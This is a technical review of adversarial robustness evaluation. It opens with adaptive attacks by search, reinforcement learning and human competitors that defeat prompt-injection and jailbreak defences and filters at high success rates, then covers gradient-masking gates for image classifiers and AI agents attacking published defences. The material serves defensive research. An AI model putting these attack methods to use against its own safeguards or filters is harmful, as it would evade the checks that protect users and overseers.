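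Nasr and colleagues used four methods, all of which propose text, score the result, keep what works and adjust:

- **Gradient:** GCG, used on one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacking language model that makes five attempts per session and learns from 32 sessions for each test case. The scores for most defences used the target's token probabilities.
- **Search:** a genetic algorithm that uses language models to write and rate candidates, with up to 800 queries.
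- **Human attackers:** an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

They chose methods for each defence rather than running all four on every one. The table gives the automated results. The search figures are for defences around Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Approach | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | search | 99% |
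| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request | search | 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | gradient | 96% |
| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | training against jailbreaks | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | training against injections | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | training against injections | search | 96% |
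| Protect AI | filter | search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | filter | search | 94% |
| Model Armor | filter | search | 90% |
| PIGuard | filter | search | 71% |
| MELON | compares tool calls with those of a second run | search | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Successive attacks on Circuit Breakers have succeeded 2%, 50% and 100% of the time. The set-ups differ, but each new result lowered the upper bound on the defence's robustness. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, giving the search information about how the defence worked raised its success rate from 76% to 95%.

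The study provides little evidence on how gradient attacks compare with the others. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable on text and recommend methods that work on the text directly, but on RPO, the only defence where they tried both, the gradient attack GCG did almost as well as reinforcement learning. The results don't show whether GCG would have failed on the other 11 defences, several of which would have required a way around filters or tool calls.

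Human attackers and the search can be compared on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This compares a group of people with a single run of the search, and Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would have done better. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

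The share of human attempts that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of attempts succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that can only block text can't make the model more vulnerable, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned.

The clearest result is about static attacks. The next table compares the success rates of a standard fixed injection and the search on the same tasks.

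| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any defence tested on that model would have received a perfect score, including one that did nothing. These models date from 2025, and the percentages may not hold for their successors, but a fixed list of attacks will have the same problem whenever developers have already trained a model to resist it.

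Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, add no robustness. The Gemini 2.5 Pro results are consistent with this, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap over 80 test cases, although the search's results also vary from run to run. PIGuard had lower attack success rates, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without.

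Nasr and colleagues also disagree with Jain and colleagues about how much the computation needed for an attack matters. Nasr and colleagues set no firm limit on it and argue that a defence isn't secure if a day of computation on a cluster of ordinary processors can break it. The disagreement hardly mattered in these tests, because almost anyone could run as many queries as the successful searches typically needed. The median number ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. GCG uses about 256,000 evaluations of a model, but the figures are not directly comparable, because each of the search's queries ran a complete assistant and needed further language models to write and rate the text.

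Success is also harder to verify for attacks on text than for attacks on images, where a wrong label proves that the attack worked. With text, a model often has to judge whether the output is harmful, and an attack can cause it to judge wrongly. When the reinforcement learner attacked StruQ, it raised its score by repeating a string many times, without achieving anything meaningful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

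The evaluation left out one family of defences, which plan all their tool calls before processing any untrusted text. In most of the chosen tasks, injected text could not have changed the plan, so the attack was certain to fail. This guarantee comes from the design, so it holds however hard an attacker searches. It covers only tasks whose steps can be fixed in advance, which rules out asking an assistant to carry out whatever an email requests.

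## Pre-screening gates and the evidence for them, 2019 to 2026

A developer who retrains a model every week can rarely do a full robustness evaluation of each version, because attacks such as AutoAttack and GCG may run the model thousands of times for each input. A pre-screening gate lets the developer concentrate these attacks where they are most likely to matter.

### Why a quick measurement can work

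A quick test is useful if it ranks models in roughly the order that a full evaluation would, even if it doesn't break them. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) compared several quick measurements on language models with an ensemble of attacks that need far more compute. The measurements included direct prompting, which simply makes the harmful request, and a gradient attack on the embeddings. Direct prompting had a low success rate, yet both measurements predicted the ensemble's results well, with a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94, using about a thousandth of the compute.

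For image classifiers, the loss gradient at an unaltered image already gives some information about robustness. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε could raise the loss by at most ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured this norm on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows two of their three pairs of networks, with attacks limited to ε = 4/255.

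| Network | Training | Accuracy under PGD (10 steps) | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average norm | Norm where PGD failed | Norm where PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 0.25% | 0% | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 39.98% | 34.96% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B | ordinary | 2.77% | 0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | adversarial | 59.25% | 56.16% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |

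In all three pairs, the ordinary network's norm was 53 to 104 times that of its robust counterpart. One backward pass per image would be enough to tell the two networks apart.

A small gradient norm also seems to contribute to robustness, not only result from it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B to keep this norm small on unaltered images, without adversarial examples, and it kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial training reached 56.12% but took about 60% more computation. The method worked only on networks with smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 with ReLUs could not learn the objective, but one with GELU, a smooth alternative, reached about 30%, close to what adversarial training achieves on that architecture.

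They call a small gradient norm a necessary condition for robustness, but the first row of the table shows that it isn't sufficient. PGD failed on 25 of the 10,000 images (0.25%), and the average gradient norm on those images was 0.030, hundreds of times smaller than on the images that the robust networks classified correctly under attack. AutoAttack succeeded on all 25. The network was probably so confident about these images that the gradient of its loss had almost vanished, which is the kind of masking that Croce and Hein's second loss corrects. A gate that treated a small gradient as a sign of robustness would have rated these images as the most robust.

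Gradients can also help a tester choose inputs. In *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025) clipped the gradient at each input and measured the percentage of its entries that were zero. Across their data sets, the inputs with the lowest percentage were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly chosen ones. The measure transferred between types of network, so an attacker can compute it on one model and use it to select inputs for another. Selecting inputs this way made their black-box attack outperform the usual query-based method by 30.4%.

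This is a sensible way for a tester with a limited query budget to look for a first failure. However, the failure rate on the selected inputs would overstate the rate on all inputs, because the selection favours weak ones. If a rounding step makes every entry zero, all inputs score 100% and the measure cannot rank them.

### FOSC measures how far an attack has got

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, wanted to know how well PGD had done its job on each training image. The loss is a poor guide because its highest reachable value differs from image to image. They proposed the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), computed at the attacked input xᵏ, which PGD reaches after k steps from the original x⁰:

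c(xᵏ) = max ⟨x − xᵏ, ∇L(xᵏ)⟩ = ε‖∇L(xᵏ)‖₁ − ⟨xᵏ − x⁰, ∇L(xᵏ)⟩

The maximum is over every x within the budget, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The formula estimates how much further the loss could rise if it kept rising linearly from xᵏ to the best allowed point.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 0.03, and the gradient at the attacked image is (4, −2). The attack has raised the first pixel by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. Then ε‖∇L‖₁ is 0.03 × 6 = 0.18, the inner product of the perturbation and the gradient is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10, and FOSC is 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08. The whole 0.08 comes from the second pixel, which the attack should have darkened. Moving that pixel from +0.01 to −0.03 would raise the loss by about 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. If the attack makes that move and the gradient stays the same, FOSC falls to zero.

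The gradient norm is 6 both before and after that move. Wang and colleagues rejected the norm as a measure of convergence because an attack can be finished at the edge of the budget while the loss is still steep. FOSC can also reach zero inside the budget if the gradient is zero. On an ordinary network, that usually means the attack has found a local peak, but on a flat stretch of the rounding filter it means only that the attack never moved.

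On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues sorted attacked images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. The network's accuracy fell almost linearly as FOSC decreased. They then used FOSC to schedule training, stopping PGD early at first and letting it converge more fully as training went on. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) uses the same formula for the same purpose when adapting a pre-trained model to a new task from a few examples.

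A FOSC value depends on the attack as well as the model. Running PGD for more steps usually lowers it, so two models can be compared fairly only under the same attack.

### Unstable TRADES runs and a rugged loss

The best evidence for FOSC as an alarm comes from TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. TRADES trains a network to classify clean images correctly and adds a penalty, with weight β, for giving different scores to a clean image and its attacked copy. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that runs that differed only in their random seed could end very differently. These are two such runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

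| Attack | Accuracy, regular run | Accuracy, unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Auto-PGD, second loss | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| All of AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A developer who chose between these networks by PGD accuracy would pick the unstable one, which is only about half as robust as the other. Each of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, run alone, would still have overestimated the unstable network's accuracy by nearly nine points. Square Attack, which uses no gradient, exposed most of the difference.

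The masking came from a jagged loss surface. Li and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found that it was jagged for the unstable network and smooth for the regular one. On a jagged surface, the gradient is often large, but its direction changes after each step. PGD therefore fails to settle and ends at a point where, judging by the gradient, the loss could still be increased, which gives a high FOSC. During the unstable run, FOSC jumped within a single epoch, or pass through the training data, while PGD accuracy changed only slightly. In the same epoch, the gradient's signs at different PGD steps agreed less.

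FOSC would have been zero on a flat loss. The TRADES results are therefore strong evidence that a high FOSC can reveal masking, but they aren't evidence that a low FOSC rules it out.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. Unstable runs were common under ordinary settings. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven of ten at 256, and none at 512. With β = 1, all ten were unstable at every batch size. Raising β to 6 nearly eliminated the instability. CIFAR-10 was much less affected, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at higher values.

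Li and colleagues attribute the instability to the penalty. Training attacks search for images whose scores differ from the clean image's, and the network learns to keep the scores close. It can do this by becoming robust or by making such images hard to find with a gradient. When FOSC rose, the network's accuracy on attacked training images approached its accuracy on clean ones and sometimes exceeded it, so the attack was making some images easier to classify.

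Some runs recovered without help after one large, disruptive training update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch whenever FOSC had exceeded a threshold in the previous epoch. They also did not save versions of the network with a high FOSC. Averaged over the affected seeds, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy shrank from 14.7 points to 4.5, about the same as in regular runs. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, so the intervention improved the networks as well as the measurements. It added little computation because the validation attack already computes the gradients that FOSC needs.

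A 2024 defence that combines predictions from several image resolutions and network layers had the same kind of loss surface. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the defence's loss along the direction of a known adversarial example and a random direction perpendicular to it, and found a surface full of spikes that would trap a gradient attack. Two existing tests for gradient masking would have given strong evidence that the original evaluation was unreliable.

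### RDI and the zero-cost proxy

Other quick scores dispense with attacks altogether. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, proposed the Robustness Difference Index, which also needs no gradient. It works as follows:

1. Run unaltered test inputs through the network and record each one's feature vector, a list of numbers from near the end of the network.
2. Group the inputs by the label the network gives them, and average each group's vectors to find its centre.
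3. Compute IntraD, the average distance from inputs to the centre of their own class, and InterD, the average distance from the class centres to the centre of them all.
4. Combine the two distances:

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If the classes form tight clusters that lie far apart, an attacker should have to push an input further to change its label, so a high score should mean a robust network.

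Song and colleagues tested 36 networks on five sets of images and one of spoken words. Within each set, RDI ranked the networks in exactly the same order as their accuracy under attack. On average, RDI took 4.43 seconds and a PGD evaluation took 133.39 seconds. Almost all adversarially trained networks also scored higher on RDI than their ordinary versions.

These results are impressive, but they show only that RDI predicted how well 36 networks without adversarial training withstood weak attacks. Under strong attacks, the accuracy of such networks falls to near zero, as Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) note in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, which would leave almost nothing to rank. On CIFAR-10, the PGD attack had a budget of 0.1, but its ten steps of 0.0025 could move a pixel at most 0.025 from its starting point. The best network kept 27% accuracy.

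Clean accuracy is a useful comparison because it takes even less compute than RDI. On CIFAR-100, it ranks the six networks in the same order as RDI. On CIFAR-10, it orders pairs of networks no better than guessing, while RDI orders every pair correctly, so RDI captures something that clean accuracy does not.

RDI's main limit is that it uses only unaltered inputs, so two networks that produce the same feature vectors on those inputs get the same score, even if they respond very differently to small changes. For example, someone could modify a network so that a faint pattern of dots, absent from every test image, switches its answer. The network's RDI would stay the same, although an attacker could now change the network's answer by adding the dots.

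Feng and colleagues went further and scored networks before training. They wanted to search for robust designs, and conventional methods need to train many candidates. Their score uses the random weights that a network starts with:

R = −exp(tK) · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂ / h

K measures how similarly different inputs would change the weights during training. Theory links this similarity to how well the network will learn, and the constant t balances the two factors. The last factor measures how quickly the input gradient changes over a step of length h in the direction z given by the gradient's signs. A loss whose gradient changes slowly should be harder to attack. The formula does not follow entirely from the theory, which requires a version of K computed on adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues used the clean version instead, after observing how it relates to robustness.

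Scoring 1,000 random designs took 0.017 GPU-days, or about 24 minutes on one graphics processor, which was more than 20 times faster than earlier searches for robust designs. After adversarial training, the highest-scoring design kept 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, more than any of the alternatives compared.

However, the score is only a rough measure of robustness. Feng and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. On 223 adversarially trained networks, τ was 0.33, higher than for any other score that needs no training. This means the score ordered about two-thirds of pairs correctly, compared with half for guessing. On a larger collection without adversarial training, the correlation disappeared under stronger Square and Auto-PGD attacks, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the near-zero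 accuracies in that collection. They also report that the score favours designs without skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, although networks without these connections often train badly.

A τ of 0.33 is enough for picking promising designs from a pool of 1,000, because the designer then tests the winner properly. It would be far too low for deciding which finished systems can skip a full evaluation.

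### Auto-ART's gate

Auto-ART, the framework that Talluri published in April 2026, combines a score called FOSC with one called RDI in a single gate. It is a preprint by one author, who tested the gate on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The procedure starts with the gate and continues with a larger evaluation:

1. Compute FOSC on the test inputs and RDI on 500 of them.
2. If FOSC exceeds 0.1, flag the gradients as unreliable and adjust the weights that guide the choice of attacks.
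3. Run attacks under five measures of the size of a change, and report both the average and the worst result.
4. Evaluate defences, map the results to regulations and standards, and compare them with pass marks.

Elsewhere, Talluri describes a stricter rule that flags masking when two of three signals are present: FOSC above 0.1, a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results, and gradient sensitivity to small random noise above 0.1. The unstable TRADES run, with a gap of 16.6 points between PGD and Square Attack, would narrowly meet the second condition. The experiment that removes signals one at a time uses RDI instead of sensitivity to noise. Anyone building the gate from the description has to choose between these rules.

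That experiment used 12 cases known to have masked gradients. "Discrepancy" in the table is the gap between white-box and black-box results.

| Signals used | Rank agreement with AutoAttack (τ) | Masked cases flagged | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSC, RDI and discrepancy | 0.82 | 92% | 30× |
| RDI and discrepancy | 0.80 | 67% | 31× |
| FOSC and discrepancy | 0.61 | 88% | 1.2× |
| FOSC and RDI | 0.81 | 83% | 28× |
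| FOSC only | 0.54 | 75% | 45× |
| RDI only | 0.78 | 42% | 30× |

RDI contributes most of the ranking, and FOSC contributes most of the detection. RDI flags few masked cases on its own, as expected of a score that uses no gradient.

The 92% figure comes from detecting 11 of 12 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to almost 100%. Talluri also chose the FOSC threshold to detect at least 92% of these same cases, so the figure measures fit to those cases rather than performance on new ones. The abstract describes it as the share of flagged configurations that were truly masked, but all 12 cases were masked, so neither that share nor the false alarm rate can be estimated from them.

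Auto-ART's FOSC is also a different quantity from the one that Wang and colleagues defined:

FOSC (Auto-ART) = average of ‖∇L(x)‖₂ over the unaltered inputs x

This is a plain gradient norm. It involves no attack and no budget, so it cannot measure whether an attack has converged. For the two-pixel gradient (4, −2), it gives 4.5. The original formula gave 0.08 for the unfinished attack and zero for the finished one.

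Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found large gradient norms at unaltered images in fragile networks whose gradients were usable. Their ordinary Swin-B had an average ℓ1 norm of 3,892 over 150,528 input numbers. Its average ℓ2 norm must then be at least 3,892/√150,528, or about 10, which is 100 times Auto-ART's threshold. PGD reduced that network's accuracy to 2.77%. The threshold comes from CIFAR-10 and might need changing for ImageNet, but the error would still be in the same direction, because the score rises with fragility whether or not the gradient is masked.

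Talluri's results on the ten RobustBench models fit this reading. The two models that the gate flagged, with scores of 0.11 and 0.14, were the least robust, with 60.27% and 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, respectively. Talluri regards their scores as consistent with unreliable gradients, but ordinary fragility would explain them equally well. Across all ten models, lower FOSC went with higher robust accuracy almost as consistently as higher RDI did. The listed values give a τ of about 0.80 for FOSC and 0.87 for RDI. The reported τ for FOSC alone is much lower, at 0.54.

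Auto-ART's gate also calculates RDI differently from the original. It measures the distance between classes from one class centre to another, while Song and colleagues measure from each class centre to the overall centre. If two classes have centres 10 apart and their inputs lie 4 from their own centre on average, the original formula gives (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2 and Auto-ART's gives (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. Song and colleagues had criticised an earlier index, ROBY, for measuring centre to centre, because this gives the two kinds of distance unequal weight. Their evidence for RDI therefore doesn't automatically apply to Auto-ART's version. Talluri also says the original was tested only on convolutional networks, although Song and colleagues included an image transformer and two speech transformers.

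The runtime figures are inconsistent. In the text, RDI takes about 12 seconds per model and AutoAttack about 360, which gives the advertised factor of 30. In the table of runtimes, RDI takes 11.8 seconds on the largest network and AutoAttack 5,420, a factor of about 460, yet the table also gives the speed-up from pre-screening as 30.2. On either set of figures, the two scores take very little time to compute. The table has no entry for the black-box attack that the discrepancy signal requires, so the runtime of the full gate is unclear.

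Most of the time saved by the complete pipeline comes from elsewhere. On the largest network, the pipeline took 863 seconds, of which the attacks took 847, while AutoAttack took 6.3 times as long as the whole pipeline. The attacks that Talluri lists for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ measures all use gradients. Part of Auto-ART's saving therefore comes from leaving out a gradient-free search like Square Attack, the attack that exposed the unstable TRADES networks.

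Testing under several measures is valuable even without the gate, because robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst measure than under ℓ∞ alone. Talluri acknowledges that the thresholds may need recalibrating for other data and models, and that FOSC is less informative for non-differentiable components.

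## What a gate can say about non-differentiable components, and how to design around it

Talluri does not explain why FOSC is "less informative for non-differentiable components", but the reason follows from the formulas. A flat component has zero gradient, which makes FOSC zero, the same value that indicates a fully converged attack. This suggests that the warning is too mild.

### Why FOSC is silent at a zero gradient

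Both terms of the original FOSC formula contain the gradient, so a zero gradient makes FOSC zero, whatever the attack has done. Wang and colleagues list a zero gradient as one of two ways for an attack to reach optimal convergence, but with a rounding step, the gradient and FOSC are both zero before the attack makes its first update.

Auto-ART's version, an average gradient length, is also zero for a flat system. The lowest score among the ten RobustBench models that Talluri tested was higher, at 0.04. The 0.1 threshold can therefore catch masking only if the masking makes gradients large, as in the jagged TRADES networks.

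Averaging can also hide a smooth path that would exceed the threshold on its own. Suppose a system sends 80% of its inputs through a rounding step, where the gradient is zero, and the other 20% along a smooth path, where the gradient has an average length of 0.4. The overall average is 0.08, so the gate raises no flag, although the smooth path alone scores four times the threshold. Adding flat components can only lower the overall average.

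### The rounding filter in Auto-ART's gate

Talluri reports no test of a system like the rounding filter, so the results here are calculated by hand from the published rules. The stricter rule requires two of three signals: FOSC above 0.1, gradient sensitivity to noise above 0.1, and a white-box/black-box gap above 0.15.

If PGD attacks the filter at x = 0.43 with a budget of 0.08, using h(x) as the loss and starting at the input itself, FOSC is zero. The noise signal doesn't fire, because the gradient is zero at all ten of the samples Talluri uses (with a standard deviation of 0.01) and so doesn't vary. If the program divides by the gradient's length, it gets 0/0, stored as "not a number". Comparing that with the 0.1 threshold returns "false", so the signal still doesn't fire. A black-box attack with wide steps finds 0.51 while PGD fails, so the gap is 1, the largest possible.

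Only one signal fires, so the filter passes. The outcome changes if the software treats the rounding step differently.

| Software's treatment of the rounding step | FOSC | Noise sensitivity | White-box/black-box gap | Two-of-three rule | FOSC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the true derivative | 0 | 0 | 1 | no flag | no flag |
| Uses a substitute slope of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no flag | flag |
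| Raises an error | none | none | none | depends on the program | depends on the program |

With the substitute slope, PGD reaches 0.51 and breaks the filter, so the gap disappears and the two-of-three rule correctly reports no masking. The simpler rule in Auto-ART's main procedure, which uses FOSC alone, wrongly reports masking once the gradient becomes useful. An error is safe if the gate stops and shows it, but if the program catches the error and records a zero, the outcome is the same as in the first row.

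The two-of-three rule has a more basic fault. When neither gradient score raises a flag, the rule disregards a black-box attack that succeeded where the gradient attack failed, even though that success demonstrates a failure of the system and the gradient scores are only indirect evidence.

Even the gap can stay below its threshold. Suppose the test inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all the filter's original decisions count as correct. At a budget of 0.08, an attacker can flip the decision for the 16% of inputs between 0.42 and 0.58. PGD flips none, so the gap is 0.16, just enough to fire. At a budget of 0.07, the gap is 0.14, and none of the three signals fires.

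RDI, the gate's other score, still produces a number for the filter. With the same evenly spread inputs and the rounded value as the only feature, the accepted inputs are centred at 0.3 and the rejected ones at 0.8. Inputs lie 0.12 from their own group's centre on average, so Auto-ART's formula gives (0.5 − 0.12)/0.5 = 0.76. Without the rounding step, the score would be 0.75. Both scores are above 0.7, the range Talluri labels "high robustness".

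RDI can therefore help decide which systems to test first, but it can't show whether a gradient attack worked, because removing the rounding step hardly changes the score. RDI also takes its features from a network's second-to-last layer, which a decision tree doesn't have. In Auto-ART's README, Talluri lists the boosted-tree libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost among the supported software, but gives no rule for models that have neither a gradient nor a layer of features.

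### How much a pass is worth

The gate's 92% detection rate comes from 12 masked systems, and Talluri does not say how many of them were flat. Suppose half of all masked systems are flat, and the gate never flags those but flags 92% of the rest. Its detection rate is then 0.5 × 92%, or 46%.

A developer needs to know how often a system that passed the gate is masked. This also depends on the share of systems that are masked and the share of unmasked systems that the gate wrongly flags, neither of which Talluri measured. If these are 20% and 10%, then out of 1,000 systems, 200 are masked and 800 are not, and 720 of those 800 pass.

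| Assumed detection rate | Masked systems that pass | Share of passed systems that are masked |
|---|---|---|
| 92%, as reported | 16 | 2.2% |
| 62%, about the lowest rate compatible with 11 of 12 | 76 | 9.5% |
| 46%, if half of masked systems are flat | 108 | 13.0% |
| 31%, if both problems apply | 138 | 16.1% |

Flat systems therefore make a passing system about six times as likely to be masked, raising the risk from 2.2% to 13.0%. If only 5% of all systems are masked, the risk is lower but still rises from 0.5% to 3.1%. The increase depends mainly on the share of masked systems that are flat, which probably varies widely between organisations. A company that tests image classifiers with ordinary layers might have almost no flat systems, while one that tests malware filters or assistants with tools might have mostly flat ones.

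The overall average does not apply when a developer knows that a system is flat. If the gate never detects masking in such systems and keeps its 10% false alarm rate, then 200 of the 920 systems that pass are masked. A pass therefore raises the probability of masking slightly, from 20% to 21.7%, because the gate has removed only sound systems.

### A gate that reports when it does not apply

A better gate would check whether its gradient measurements are informative before using them. It would also have more than two possible results, because "we found no failure" and "this test cannot find failures here" call for different next steps.

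| Step | Cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every component between the input and the decision | Staff time, no computation | Steps hidden in a library or run by a supplier |
| 2. Check for gradients that are zero, absent or useless | One backward and two forward passes per input | Gradients that help a little but lead away from the worst inputs |
| 3. Return "not applicable" if that check fails | More systems go on to slower tests | Readers who treat the result as a pass |
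| 4. Run a small black-box or random search | About 100,000 runs of the system | Failures that take more queries to find |
| 5. Plant a known failure and attack it | A new final layer for each input tested | Real failures that are harder to find than the planted one |
| 6. Send the remaining systems to adaptive testing | Expert work on each system | Attacks that the experts don't think of |

The list in the first step should cover the system as deployed. An image service may decode a JPEG file, resize the picture and round the pixels before passing it to the network. A tester who loads only the network will get valid gradients for the network, but they won't account for those earlier steps. For each component, the tester can record whether the output jumps, whether it involves randomness, and whether a score is available before any cut-off is applied.

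For the second step, Pintor and colleagues check a small random sample of inputs before running the attack on all of them, and report a problem if even one input has a zero gradient or causes an error. This avoids the fault in Auto-ART's average. But the sample must be large enough to include every path. If 10% of inputs take a flat path, a random sample of 10 inputs misses it 35% of the time, and a sample of 30 misses it 4% of the time. When the check finds a zero gradient, the tester can work backwards from the loss, looking at the gradient at each component's output, to find the component across which it becomes zero. That component is the one to replace or attack differently.

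A non-zero gradient needs a further check because it may point the wrong way. The tester can move the input along the gradient and run the system once more to see whether the loss rises. For example, the altered filter subtracts 0.01x from its rounded value, so its slope at 0.43 is −0.01. Based on the gradient, moving down to 0.35 should raise the loss by 0.0008, but the loss falls from 0.4957 to 0.3965 because the input crosses a rounding boundary. A test for zeros would miss this fault. A smooth but strongly curved network can also fail this check, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but does not prove masking.

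A "not applicable" result is useful only if the software that receives it doesn't treat it as a pass. Automated build systems often have only two outcomes, so the safest setting is to block release until somebody records the result of another test. If the tester finds a good substitute derivative, gradient attacks apply again, and the report should name the substitute.

How long the fourth step takes depends almost entirely on the speed of the system. A search with 1,000 queries on each of 100 inputs requires 100,000 runs, which take under two minutes at a thousandth of a second each. An assistant that needs ten seconds per run would take more than 11 days, so its tester would have to use far fewer queries or run many copies in parallel. The search should use steps comparable in size to the whole budget.

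Any success in this step should fail the system on that input, without a vote. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. If the search fails on all 100 randomly chosen inputs, we can be 95% confident only that it would succeed on no more than about 3% of inputs, and a better search could succeed on many more. Randomness can also defeat the search, as in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, so a system with random components should go to adaptive testing even if the search finds nothing, unless the tester can fix the random numbers.

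For the rounding filter, the new gate lists the rounding step, finds a zero gradient and returns "not applicable". At a budget of 0.08, the black-box search finds the input 0.51 and the filter fails. At 0.06, the search correctly finds nothing, and the tester uses the substitute slope in the final stage, based on the planted example. Because the filter takes a single number as input, a tester could also list all the rounding intervals within the 0.06 budget and prove that the filter is robust at that budget.

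In the earlier arithmetic, suppose the new checks catch 90% of flat masked systems, the detection rate for the others stays at 92%, and false alarms stay at 10%. Overall detection is then 91%, and the share of passed systems that are masked falls from 13.0% to 2.4%. False alarms would probably rise, because a robust system with a rounding step now gets "not applicable" as well. That adds time to later testing but does not give the developer false confidence.

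Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of faults but can't show that a program has no faults. The comparison also applies to this gate.

### Whether adaptive testing can become cheap

The last step is the hardest to make routine. Tramèr and colleagues found that nearly all designers of new defences had tried adaptive attacks by 2020, up from almost none in 2017. They still broke all 13 defences they examined, using only known techniques, and described the problem as methodological. No single attack worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

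Five years later, two of the same researchers helped to test that claim with AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to break published defences for image classifiers. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and selected 211, but could get only 51 implementations, from 46 papers, to run. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

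An agent received the defence's code, a version it could run, a budget and 1,000 images. It succeeded if it reduced the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images. The researchers split the work into four stages because agents that had to write a whole attack at once almost always failed. The table shows how many of the 51 real defences reached each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
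|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on images in the required format | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Make a single gradient step work | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Break it with repeated steps | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Carlini and colleagues note that success at the middle stages is partly a matter of judgement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on real defences, failed most often at the first stage, before gradients were involved. It failed on twenty defences there, mostly because they changed the image with complicated ordinary Python code that the agent struggled to convert into array operations.

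Nine more failed at the second stage, almost always because of a non-differentiable component with no obvious smooth replacement. Another nine failed at the third, single-step stage, where every gradient was nonzero but gave no useful direction. In one case, the agent had wrapped the non-differentiable step in a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. A gate that checked only for zeros would have accepted all nine. The single-step stage, which corresponds to the extra run proposed for the gate's second step, caught 9 of 22.

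The agents broke some defences with discontinuous components. They reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 85.0% to 2.0%, close to what Tramèr and colleagues had achieved by hand. But they did not break two others from the same set of 13. The best attack on a defence that uses error-correcting codes left 62.9% accuracy, and the best on *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, which detects altered images, left 36.4%, down from 49.1%.

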